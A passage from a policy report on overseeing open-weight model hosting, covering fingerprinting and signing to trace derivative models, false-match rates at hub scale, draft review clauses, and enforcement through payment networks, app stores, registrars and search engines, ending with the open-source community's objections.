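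Like the gating rule for hubs, the clause gives uploaders a reason to hide that they have removed a model's guardrails. The short test can expose some of these uploaders, and suspension from every signatory hub increases the penalty they face. An uploader could also avoid the identity check by falsely naming a harmless model as the parent, and detecting that requires technical proof of where the uploaded model came from.

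An anonymous fine-tuner who won't accept these conditions can publish on a hub outside the agreement or through BitTorrent. Inference providers that signed the agreement would still ask where the model came from and could refuse to run it. The remaining users would be people with their own hardware, customers of hosts that never signed, and people renting machines whose owners can't see what their renters run.

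## Tracing derivative models by fingerprint and signature

An uploader can avoid the duties attached to a powerful model by claiming that their derivative came from a harmless one. Fingerprints help a hub catch this, because they are features of a model's weights or behaviour that identify the model it came from. The hub may also want to check who published the file and whether anyone has changed it since, which it can do if the file has a cryptographic signature, a practice known as model signing.

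Hubs currently rely on uploaders to say which model theirs was derived from. Hugging Face has a field for naming a model's parent, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier finding that over 60% of the hub's models have no documented parent.

Volunteers have investigated most of the known disputes. In July 2025, an anonymous group argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, citing a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' weights. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7 on that measure. Huawei denied the claim, the group's analysis went offline, and no neutral body could repeat the calculation.

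### Comparing weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, each with its own row of weights. Training starts from random weights, so the first unit in one model would resemble the first unit in a separately trained model only by chance. Fine-tuning adjusts each unit's weights but leaves the unit in its place.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether two models share an ancestor. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matched units are in the same positions. Unrelated models would line up perfectly by chance once in 24 times if a layer had four units, and once in 3.6 million times if it had ten. The test combines the results from every layer into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would line up at least this well by chance.

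Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairings of 21 models that share the same design. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. It linked Llemma to Llama 2 even though Llemma's developers had trained it on a further 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of the original amount, which is more than the one-third that the EU treats as a significant change. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

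Someone could defeat this version by reordering the units, which doesn't affect the model's answers. A second version therefore matches the units twice, using two different sets of internal signals, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Reordering changes both matchings in the same way, so they still agree if the models are related. This version also works on models with different designs. It lacks the mathematical guarantee of the first, but it separated the 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones.

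Models can also be related without sharing any weights. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, for example, come from the same developer and a similar training process. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) shows that earlier methods struggle to distinguish such pairs from unrelated models, and proposes a measure that separates them better. A hub shouldn't treat this kind of match as evidence of descent, because the smaller model may be much less capable than its larger relative.

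### Comparing internal activations

*REEF* (2024) introduced a method that gives two models the same inputs and compares their activations, the numbers a model produces internally as it processes text. According to *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), the method was meant to find relationships between models that weight comparison might miss after fine-tuning, pruning or merging. The tester needs the model file and enough computing power to run it.

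Unrelated models can process text in similar ways, which makes tracing difficult. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on seven families of models, counting two models as a match if they scored at least 0.5.

| Method | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| PCS (weights) | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS (weights) | 93.9% | 0% |
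| REEF (activations) | 100% | 100% |
| CREF (activations) | 100% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff (activations) | 100% | 71.4% |
| TrFP (activations) | 100% | 0% |

Most methods faced 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. PCS faced slightly fewer because it couldn't read one type of compressed model.

REEF's result is partly due to the threshold. Related pairs averaged 0.889 and unrelated pairs 0.728, so a higher threshold would have prevented some of the errors. The similarity measure itself is also partly at fault. With 200 inputs and 8,192 activations for each, two sets of random numbers had a similarity of 0.976. Correcting the formula reduced this to 0.001, but unrelated trained models still averaged 0.69, and one Qwen3 model scored as more similar to a separately trained Qwen2.5 model than to its own chat version.

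Tang and colleagues' TrFP avoids this by measuring how much each layer changes the activations it receives. It made no errors in their comparison, but other researchers should test it on more than seven model families before a hub relies on it.

### Secret questions inserted by the releaser

Before publishing a model, a releaser can also fingerprint it by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret question. Anyone who knows the question and answer can later check a suspect model through an ordinary chat service, without seeing its weights. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) presented what it calls the first recipe for fingerprinting models that generate text in this way.

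*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) lists the main requirements for a fingerprint. It shouldn't make the model worse at its normal work, unrelated models shouldn't give the secret answer, and outsiders shouldn't be able to recognise the question. Asking several questions makes a coincidental match very unlikely. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each answer, and the chances were independent, it would give three correct answers only once in a billion times.

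However, an inserted fingerprint works only if the releaser adds it before publication, so it can't help with models that are already public. The secret also loses much of its value once the releaser reveals it to prove a claim. Inserted fingerprints can catch careless copying, but they protect poorly against a host that wants to hide what it is running. Nasery and colleagues showed that such a host could evade checks based on ten recent methods while keeping the model useful.

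### Comparing ordinary answers

A tester can also compare models' ordinary answers for signs that one derives from another. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give each model the same random prompts and record the first token of each reply. They then check whether the suspect model's tokens match those of its possible parent more often than those of unrelated "control" models.

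Suppose the suspect and the possible parent agree on 400 of 1,000 prompts, while the closest control agrees with the suspect on 300. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 500,000 comparisons. If the suspect and the possible parent agreed on only 310 prompts, the gap could easily be due to chance.

The test covered more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, it found 80–90% of the true relationships, and 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct. Nearly all positive results were correct when the test started with one suspected parent, which is closer to what a hub does when it checks an uploader's declaration. However, none of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the test works on the largest models.

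Using more prompts found more true relationships but also more false ones. With 100,000 prompts, even a gap between 31% and 30% would be too large to attribute to chance, but it could still come from similar training data rather than descent. The p-value accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts.

Accuracy also depends on the controls. In the more varied of the two collections of models, using only four randomly chosen controls reduced the share of correct results to below 10%. Testing a medical model requires other medical models as controls, because models specialized in the same subject often give the same answers.

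*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more cautious test, which produces a short list of possible ancestors with a stated probability that the list includes all the true ones. This would suit a human reviewer, who could check each candidate by other means.

### Merging, compression and distillation

The four approaches differ in which changes they survive. The table covers ordinary changes, not attempts to hide a model's origin.

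| Approach | Access needed | Fine-tuning | Merging | Compression | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model file | Usually survives | Survives | Survives lower precision; pruning can defeat simple versions | Cannot find the teacher |
| Activations | Model file and hardware to run it | Survives | Survives | Usually survives | Not reliable for finding the teacher |
| Secret questions | Answers only | Usually survives | Weakens | Survives lower precision | Probably lost |
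| Ordinary answers | Answers only | Usually survives | Uncertain | Probably survives | May find the teacher |

Most of the evidence suggests that fingerprints survive fine-tuning. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its secret questions still worked on most models after further training on general instructions or medical conversations. Tang and colleagues found that the two simple weight comparisons gave some heavily trained models much lower scores, while TrFP's scores stayed close to 1.

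Merging is harder for secret-question fingerprints to survive because it dilutes them. *FPEdit* (2025) merged a fingerprinted Llama 2 model with a clean one and found that the fingerprint survived less often as the clean model's share increased. *EverTracer* (2025) reports better survival for its own method.

Comparing weights can sometimes reveal the proportions in which models were merged, because the merged weights are roughly an average of the parents' weights. Bin Adil and Aamir estimated proportions of 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1% for a model whose maker had published them as 36%, 34% and 30%. But their tool needs a list of possible parents, and leaving out a true parent can make the percentages meaningless. An agreement would also have to set the share at which a merged model counts as a derivative of a dangerous one.

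Storing weights at lower precision has little effect on fingerprinting. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool gave a 4-bit copy of a Mistral model a similarity score of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. Pruning, which removes parts of a model, is more disruptive. Tang and colleagues examined versions of Llama 2 that developers had pruned from 7 billion parameters to 2.7 or 1.3 billion. PCS's similarity scores fell almost to zero, while TrFP's remained stable.

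Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate another model's answers. The student doesn't have to inherit any of the teacher's weights, so *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) labels such pairs as unrelated in its tests, and Zhu and colleagues treat them as independent. If the student began as a copy of a third model, comparing weights would identify that model and miss the teacher. Comparing answers might reveal the teacher's influence. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) proposes a newer test of this kind and evaluates it on 149 models, including distilled ones. But finding the teacher is not yet reliable, so an agreement should use ability tests for distilled models.

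A model with its guardrails removed is probably among the easiest derivatives to trace, since removing them takes only a small change to the weights. But a fingerprint shows only which model a derivative came from, so the hub would still have to test whether the derivative refuses harmful requests.

### What a signature shows

To sign a model, the publisher first calculates a hash, an identifier derived from the file's contents that changes if the file does. The publisher then signs the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes the signature with the model. Anyone who downloads the model can recalculate the hash and use the publisher's public key to check that it matches the one the publisher signed.

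*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that can sign models of any size and format. According to HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, Nvidia's model catalogue is adopting the standard.

How much a signature reveals about who published a model depends on how the key is tied to an identity. OpenSSF lets publishers use Sigstore, an existing signing service, or their own keys and certificates. With Sigstore, the person checking the model specifies who should have signed it and which login service confirms that identity, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. With a self-signed certificate, the publisher can choose any name, so the signature can show that the same key signed two models but not who holds the key.

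A valid signature also doesn't show that a model is safe. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that a signature confirms that a model is exactly what its creators intended. A model intended to help with cyberattacks can have an equally valid signature. An anonymous publisher can leave a model unsigned or, if a hub requires a signature, create a new key for each account.

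Signing is still useful against impersonation. If Z.AI signs GLM-5.3, a host can detect an altered copy published under Z.AI's name. Converting or fine-tuning a model changes its hash, so the original signature no longer matches, but whoever made the change can sign the new version. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, looks beyond signatures to tamper-proof records about models. If each fine-tuner signed a statement containing the parent's hash, users could trace a model back through honest publishers, which would help preserve the licence information that is now lost along the way. A dishonest fine-tuner could still sign a false statement, and only a fingerprint could expose it.

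### False matches across two million uploads

Even a very accurate fingerprint produces many errors on a large hub. Suppose a hub compares each of 2 million uploads with one powerful model, and the test wrongly matches unrelated models once in 10,000 comparisons:

*2,000,000 uploads × 1 comparison × 1/10,000 = 200 wrong matches*

A hub would want to check more than one possible parent. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool has a library of 37 base models. Comparing every upload with all of them would produce:

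*2,000,000 uploads × 37 comparisons × 1/10,000 = 7,400 wrong matches*

To keep the total at 200, the hub would need an error rate of 1 in 370,000 per comparison.

As with safety classifiers, the share of matches that are wrong depends on how common the real cases are. If 20,000 of the uploads descend from a model in the library and the test finds 19,000 of them, more than a quarter of all matches would still be wrong at 37 comparisons per upload. Suspending every matched account would punish thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

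The published tests are too small to show that any tool achieves even the 1 in 10,000 rate. Bin Adil and Aamir found no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 2.8%. At that rate, comparing each upload with just one model would produce about 55,000 wrong matches. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 unrelated pairs with no false matches. Comparing 810 unrelated models with the 37 in the library would provide that many pairs, though pairs that share a model aren't fully independent.

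The test by Zhu and colleagues offers another way to control errors, because its p-values let a hub choose the false-match rate in advance. If the hub acted only on p-values below one in a billion, it would expect fewer than one chance match in all 74 million comparisons. The related pairs in their study had p-values well below that threshold. But the guarantee applies only to models with the same design and to ordinary training methods, so many uploads would need another test.

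Shared ancestry can also mislead a hub even when the statistics are right. Suppose a powerful model on the capability list is a fine-tuned version of an ordinary base model. A harmless chatbot made from the same base would match the powerful model too. The hub should also compare the upload with the base model, and treat the result as unresolved if it can't tell which is closer. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool already reports a tie when two closely related models fit about equally well.

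### Checking a new upload

Scanning the two million existing models would take considerable work, but a hub could easily keep up with new uploads. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool needs about two minutes per model because it reads only 100–300 MB of a file that may be 15 GB. At that speed, 100 machines could scan the existing models in about four weeks.

Hugging Face grew from about 2.14 million models in October 2025 to 2.9 million in July 2026, roughly 2,800 a day. Comparing each new model with 37 base models, at an error rate of 1 in 10,000, would produce about ten false matches a day. A small team could review those, along with the correct matches that contradict an uploader's declaration.

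The hub could start by checking each file's hash and signature. An unchanged copy of a known model needs no further comparison. For other uploads, an agreement could require this:

> Before publishing a derivative model, the hub must compare its weights with those of the declared parent and every model on the capability list. If the result contradicts the uploader's declaration, the hub must run a different kind of test. If the contradiction remains, a person must review it within three days, and the hub may delay publication until then. The hub must show the uploader the scores, the usual scores for unrelated models and the suspected parent, and let the uploader respond. It must not reject a model or suspend an account because of a match alone.

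The second test could compare activations, because this makes different errors from comparing weights. If it wrongly confirmed one in 100 false matches, the 7,400 errors in the earlier example would fall to 74. As with a second classifier, the real reduction would probably be smaller.

A reviewer who agrees with the match would correct the listed parent and apply the duties that come with it, such as verifying the uploader's identity. An honest mistake should carry no further penalty, because people often build on models whose history is missing or wrong and may repeat a wrong label in good faith.

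The uploader should be able to appeal under the hub's normal rules. A new reviewer should repeat the comparison, and an independent expert should be able to check it using the same files and software. That would avoid another dispute like the one over Pangu, where people argued about a score that no neutral body could verify. The hub should keep the case private until it ends, because a false accusation of copying could damage a small company's reputation.

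A model shouldn't be cleared just because no match is found. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which its developers built by adding layers to an existing model. The tool also can't read some file formats. The hub could ask uploaders for a readable version, but the tool would still miss new kinds of modification. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that someone willing to retrain a model extensively could also escape detection.

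The studies described here also do not cover image models, since they tested language models. Many deepfake models are add-ons to image generators, so a hub may have no complete set of weights to compare. For these add-ons, the name, sample images and a test of the output are more useful than a fingerprint.

The procedure is ready for a trial on large language models, with matches used only to start a review. Most research in this field has a different purpose; *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, surveys fingerprinting as a way to audit copyright. A company with one suspected copy can spend months gathering more evidence before it sues, but a hub has to decide thousands of cases quickly. A signatory hub should therefore run the tests for several months on models whose parents it already knows, without acting on the results, and publish the error rate. It could then begin reviewing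 new uploads if that rate was low enough for its staff to handle.

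## Using app stores, payment networks and domain registrars for enforcement

Fingerprint checks and takedown rules work only on hosts that agree to them. A host that refuses to sign may still need a bank to take card payments, an app store to distribute its app, a registrar to keep its web address working and a search engine to bring it visitors. Companies of all four kinds have already acted against businesses that had no say in the rules, so their record helps show how far an agreement could affect hosts that haven't signed it.

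### How card rules reached Civitai

A card network such as Visa or Mastercard sets the rules for card payments. An acquiring bank receives the money for the merchant, and a payment processor such as Stripe usually deals with the merchant directly. Each company imposes the network's rules on the next, much as a flow-down clause would. These rules are easier to enforce than those in model licences because a merchant needs the processor for every sale, whereas someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from the releaser.

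Civitai, the hub for image models, sells memberships and a currency called Buzz, which users spend on generating images. It therefore relied on its payment processor, which objected to some of its content in spring 2025. On 23 April, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It kept models of real people but made them harder to find and stopped them from earning money.

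These changes didn't satisfy the processor. On 20 May, Civitai told its users that card payments would stop three days later, but the processor withdrew a day early without warning. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) explains that some payment companies treat AI sites with adult content as high-risk even when the content is legal and moderated. Civitai still had enough money to run for months, and it promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers while it looked for another processor.

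When users asked why Civitai kept the new rules after they had failed, it replied that other processors wouldn't begin talks without them. On 22 May it announced that it would also remove every model and image of a real person, including harmless ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls this a condition of continuing talks with specialist payment companies. It also cites the Take It Down Act, a US law against publishing intimate images without consent, which President Trump had signed that week. Payment pressure was therefore a major cause of the ban but probably not the only one.

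By October, Civitai was taking card payments again on Civitai Green, a separate site without adult content (Civitai (2025)). Its main site still let users generate adult images, so the processors had cut legal pornography off from card payments without removing it from the hub. Models of real people were gone from both sites.

Tensor.Art, a rival hub, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from payment processors, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported. Competing hubs often rely on the same few card networks, so one network's rule can affect several hubs at once and make it harder for users to find another large hub that offers the restricted models.

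### Where the removed models went

Some users started copying models as soon as Civitai announced the first changes. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for uses that at least one large hub prohibits or restricts. Most were for sexual content, but the sample also includes models of copyrighted characters. Of the models dated April 2025, 62% were on CivArchive, a site that lists models from other hubs and publishes no content policy. Nearly four-fifths of those came from Civitai on 24 April, the day after the rule change.

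Wang and colleagues suggest that the new rules may have influenced where developers published. Bulk copying by archivists seems a better explanation, because new uploads of such models to Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

In May 2026, CivArchive still offered 997 models that Civitai had removed, or 12% of the CivArchive models in the study. Users also re-uploaded about 5,000 models of real people to Hugging Face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 33,804 such models on Civitai before the ban, so the Hugging Face collection was about 15% as large. Many of the rest may have vanished from public view. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, quotes a member of the archiving project who said it could not back up "many thousands" of models, because Civitai hid them sooner than the archivists expected.

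A year later, Wang and colleagues found only 935 models advertised for making images of real people across eight hubs. The ban didn't necessarily cut the supply by 97%, because their search relied on 99 keywords and would have missed many models that didn't advertise their purpose. The number of models is also a poor measure of the amount of abuse, since people kept the copies they had already downloaded.

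Some evidence on abuse itself comes from a different website, MrDeepfakes, where people shared sexual deepfakes. It closed in early May 2025 after an unnamed "critical service provider" stopped serving it. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compares deepfake activity on three other forums with an estimate of what it would have been if neither event had happened, based on each forum's other pornographic sections. Actual activity was higher than the estimate on all three forums.

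The study can't separate the effect of the closure from that of the law, and on one forum the increase began before either. It also doesn't show whether the increases were larger than the activity lost when MrDeepfakes closed. But the closure didn't deter people from using the other forums, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that those forums were taking deepfakes down.

### Why itch.io removed more than Steam

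In July 2025, payment companies put similar pressure on two sites that sell computer games. The campaign group Collective Shout wrote to PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and others on 11 July. It urged them to stop processing payments for gaming platforms that hosted games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse, according to 404 Media. Four days later Steam, the largest PC game store, banned "certain kinds of adult content" and blamed payment companies' rules. On 23 July, the smaller store itch.io hid all its adult games from browsing and search without warning their creators.

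The stores reacted differently because they accept games differently. Valve, which runs Steam, approves every page before publication, so it could pick out particular games. Itch.io lets anyone publish and has more than 2 million pages. Its *Update on NSFW content* (2025) explains that creators' tags weren't reliable enough for it to remove only the games that broke the rules, and that a small company has limited ability to "push back". Losing PayPal would have stopped itch.io from paying many creators, including those who had never made an adult game.

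Hugging Face resembles itch.io more than Steam, because anyone can upload to it and its labels are unreliable. If a payment processor gave such a hub a few days to remove dangerous models, the hub would probably hide whole categories and review the individual models later. A hub that already tests and labels its riskiest models would have less reason to hide whole categories.

Itch.io began restoring free adult games on 31 July, while paid ones had to wait. Stripe had said it wouldn't support "content designed for sexual gratification", and creators had to make their games free to be eligible for search results again, according to Notebookcheck. Payment pressure therefore blocked sales but allowed free distribution. The same kind of pressure on open-weight models would miss most of the files, because they are already free.

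It was also hard to tell who had made the decision. In *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), Mastercard denied requiring any restrictions and said it allows all lawful purchases. Valve replied that the processors had cited a Mastercard rule and the risk to Mastercard's brand, and that Mastercard had declined to talk to it directly (GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025)). Both accounts could be accurate, because a network can write a vague rule against transactions that damage its brand, and cautious banks and processors can then apply it more widely than the network asked.

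### Nudify apps in the app stores

Apple and Google both ban "nudify" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs. In January 2026, the watchdog Tech Transparency Project found 55 of these apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store (Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026)). Apple removed 28 of them after the watchdog and the broadcaster CNBC contacted it, according to AppleWorld.Today's *Apple and Google's app stores continue to host dozens of 'nudify' apps* (2026).

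The watchdog's second investigation, published in April, focused on search and advertising and found 18 such apps in Apple's store and 20 in Google's. The two investigations differed too much to show whether the total had fallen. More worryingly, the stores' own advertisements and search suggestions sometimes led people to the apps, Campaign for Accountability reported. Together the apps had 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue, according to Android Authority (2026). Those totals include downloads and spending by people who never used the apps to undress anyone.

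This kind of enforcement should be fairly easy for app stores, which review each app before listing it and can try it on a test photograph. Both stores had a clear rule, but they still missed dozens of apps that outsiders could find by searching for words such as "undress". An agreement that relied on hosts to review models before publication could fail in the same way unless outsiders also tested the results.

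Apple also treated a large developer more leniently. It threatened to remove xAI's chatbot Grok over sexual deepfakes but didn't do so, AppleWorld.Today notes. If stores act mainly against small developers, the threat of removal will do least to deter the hosts with the most users.

### Domain registrars and trusted notifiers

A registry runs a domain ending such as .org, and registrars sell names under it. Either can make a website unreachable at its usual address by suspending the name. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain system, has contracts with the registries of generic endings and with the registrars that sell those names.

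Amendments to ICANN's contracts that took effect on 5 April 2024 gave domain registrars and registries a firmer duty to deal with abuse. When a registrar has actionable evidence that someone is using a domain for abuse, it must promptly take reasonable steps to stop or disrupt the abuse. It can consider how serious the harm is and whether suspending the domain would hurt innocent users. A registry must also act, either directly or by referring the case to the registrar. ICANN can withdraw accreditation from a registrar that persistently ignores the duty.

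ICANN's contracts define abuse narrowly, as malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), phishing, pharming (redirecting people to fake sites) and spam that helps to deliver any of these. A model file with hidden malicious code might qualify, but a working model that has lost its guardrails would not, because the duty doesn't cover what a website publishes. ICANN's bylaws also bar it from regulating content. The contracts don't cover country domains such as Colombia's .co, which Hugging Face uses for its main address.

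Some registries voluntarily go further through trusted-notifier schemes, in which they agree to prioritise reports from an organisation with expertise in a particular harm. The notifier investigates and sends its evidence, and the registry usually contacts the registrar before suspending the domain name. The .org registry has worked this way with the Internet Watch Foundation on child sexual abuse images. In 2016, the registry Donuts made a similar arrangement with the American film industry over pirated films. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticised such private deals as "shadow regulation", because copyright disputes normally go to court.

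Suspending a model hub's domain would block access to every model on the site, so it is too blunt a response to most problems there. In a 2019 framework, a group of registries and registrars recognised this problem and limited voluntary action on content to a few grave harms, including child sexual abuse material and credible incitement to violence.

A shared notifier is more useful than the suspension itself, because a payment company or small hub can't judge whether a model helps with biological weapons. An expert evaluator could test the model and send the result to all of them. The EU's Digital Services Act creates a public version of this arrangement, in which national regulators appoint "trusted flaggers" whose reports online platforms must handle first. A flagger that sends too many inaccurate reports can lose its status.

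### Removing a service from search results

Australia's eSafety regulator can order a search engine to stop showing links to the worst illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, normally within 24 hours. It must first show that people in Australia could reach such material through the search engine at least twice in the previous year, and that someone had ignored an earlier removal notice for the material. Requiring an earlier notice gives the website a chance to act before the regulator turns to an intermediary. The search company can ask a tribunal to review the order. The regulator has a similar power to order an app store to stop offering an app.

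Delisting makes a service harder to find but leaves it running. It would do little to stop people who follow a link from a chat group or search inside a hub. It is also unclear whether the delisting power covers a page that offers only model weights, since the weights aren't an image of anyone. The power better fits a nudify service that displays illegal images.

### Comparing the intermediaries with model hosts

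| | Card networks | App stores | Registrars and registries | Search engines | Model hubs and inference providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market concentration | Very high | Very high | One registry per ending, but many endings | Very high | High for hubs, lower for providers |
| Contractual power | Can cut off sales | Review and remove apps | Suspend a whole site | None needed to drop a link | Remove a model or close an account |
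| Legal exposure | Pressure both to refuse sellers and to serve them | Removal orders in Australia | ICANN can end accreditation | Delisting orders in Australia | Liability after notice in the EU |
| Identifying a violation | Hard on sites with mixed content | Fairly easy, by trying the app | Easy for phishing, hard for content | Easy once someone supplies the link | Often needs a test of the model |
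| Speed | Can be immediate | Days after an outside report | Prompt, with no fixed deadline | 24 hours in Australia | 24 hours to seven days in the draft clauses |
| Displacement | To other payments or free copies | To websites | To a new domain | To direct links | To other hubs, torrents or local copies |
| Wrongful removal | Can affect a whole business | Affects one app | Affects everything on the site | Affects one page or site | Usually affects one model |

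Market concentration matters more than speed for enforcement. Card networks got two rival hubs to change their rules because both needed to accept cards. An inference provider can't put the same pressure on a customer who can switch to many other hosts. But contractual power alone achieved little in the app stores, where two companies control almost all distribution on phones and still missed obvious violations. An intermediary also needs a reason to look for problems, and taking a share of an app's revenue discourages a store from looking.

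### What carries over to model hosting

Payment pressure would work best against inference providers that refuse to sign, because their customers pay repeatedly. Wang and colleagues found that Runware, a company that sells access to hosted image models, offered 3,928 of the models they studied. The count relies on matching names and identifiers, and many of the models may be lawful, but it shows that models restricted by some hubs are available commercially. A provider could switch to cryptocurrency, as Civitai planned to do, though business customers might not follow.

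Free downloads are much harder to stop. A mirror site can offer a file without taking payments or having an app, and it can move to another domain if it loses its current one. Some people who make these models earn money from them. One group of 668 linked models advertised a service that had completed 914 paid commissions. Payment companies could disrupt a business like that, but fewer than a quarter of the models in the study linked to any outside site other than model hubs.

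It may be better to reach a free mirror through the hub that stores its files. CivArchive mostly links to files elsewhere, and for 2,099 of the models in the study, some of those files were on Hugging Face. They came from only 424 accounts. If Hugging Face signed the agreement, it could remove prohibited files and break CivArchive's links to them. Four-fifths of the repositories had no description or an empty one, so a keyword search of descriptions would miss them, but a search for identical files would find them. After a removal, the mirror could find new storage, but that would take some time and money.

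When reviewing an AI image app, an app store could require the developer to name the company that runs the app's model, and accept only companies that meet the agreement's duties. This would give inference providers a reason to sign the agreement, since app developers would need a provider that had signed. The store would have to recheck the answers from time to time, because a developer could switch providers after the review.

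These measures all depend on identifying which models to act against, which is harder than matching a known illegal image against a list. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face by searching for terms that abusers use as code, including "girl", "realistic" and "petite". A payment processor that demanded the removal of every match would also target many models unrelated to abuse.

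Mastercard says it allows lawful purchases, and a language model without guardrails is lawful to sell in most places. A card network that followed this policy would have no reason to refuse payment for one, even if the model could help with a cyberattack. The payment precedent is therefore stronger for sexual deepfakes, which a growing number of laws prohibit, than for the dangerous capabilities that most worry the cloud companies.

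### Due process when a payment company cuts off a host

The Civitai, Steam and itch.io cases are unfair in the same basic way, because a business that loses its income may not know exactly which content broke the rule, who decided that it did, or where to appeal.

Payment companies are also under contradictory pressure from governments. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to look for sellers of deepfake tools and refuse them service, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has since warned Mastercard, Visa, PayPal and Stripe that it may investigate them if they refuse customers over political or religious views (PC Gamer's *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games*). The warning followed an August 2025 executive order on the same subject. The warning doesn't clearly protect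 sellers of adult games, let alone model hosts, but it may make card networks more cautious about acting on requests made under a private agreement.

Civil-society groups have proposed safeguards for cases like these. The Manila Principles, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others published in 2015, would let governments require an intermediary to restrict content only with a court order. They also call for clear rules, the narrowest effective restriction, and a right to be heard. Requiring a court order in every case would be too slow for a model that people are using to abuse someone. An agreement could adopt the other safeguards:

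> Before the body that runs the agreement asks another company, such as an app store, payment network or domain registrar, to act against a host that has not signed, it must identify specific models or services that break both a listed rule and a law that applies to the host. It must also send the host its evidence and allow 14 days for a reply. It must ask for the narrowest action that would work. The host may appeal to someone who took no part in the decision. If the host fixes the problem or wins the appeal, the body must ask the company to restore service within two days. These steps must not delay any action that the law requires sooner.

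Requiring each request to identify a law would rule out requests about lawful language models, which is a serious loss for an agreement concerned with weapons and cyberattacks. Without that requirement, though, a private body could use card networks to impose rules that no legislature had passed. If the sponsors want payment companies to act against these models, they should first persuade a government to prohibit selling access to them without safeguards.

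The 14-day wait would also allow about 42 more downloads of an average deepfake model, at the three a day estimated earlier. The wait is still reasonable when the request could cut off a whole business, because the host may have thousands of lawful customers and need time to find the offending models. Three days should be enough for a single page or app, where a mistake does less damage.

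## Answering the open-source community's objections

An agreement with hosts needs support from the people who upload, convert and serve open-weight models, and many of them distrust any limit on how models circulate. Some object to duties like those drafted above, while others object to a ban on open-weight models, which none of these clauses would impose.

### What the July 2026 letter opposes

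On 24 July 2026, while US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter defending open weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the first signatories, including Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, Meta and Microsoft. They accept that whoever releases weights loses control of them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights". They want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against "premature restrictions on open models".

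The letter doesn't cover what a hub or an inference provider should do. A signatory could consistently support removing deepfake models, which people have demonstrably used to cause harm, and still regard an identity check on downloads as a premature restriction. The letter therefore isn't evidence that its signatories oppose duties on hosts or would accept them.

Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "Free AI should be great for chips" in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). Microsoft, which organised the letter according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), rents out computing power. Tom's Hardware points out that Meta, Mistral and the other model developers on the first list already publish weights. The Linux Foundation, which looks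 after the licence Nvidia used for one of its Nemotron models, has a smaller stake.

The later signatories matter more to an agreement because many of them are hosts. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 names, including Amazon, inference providers such as Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten, and the makers of Ollama and LM Studio. These companies would have to pay for the duties drafted above, so they have a reason to oppose them whatever the duties' merits.

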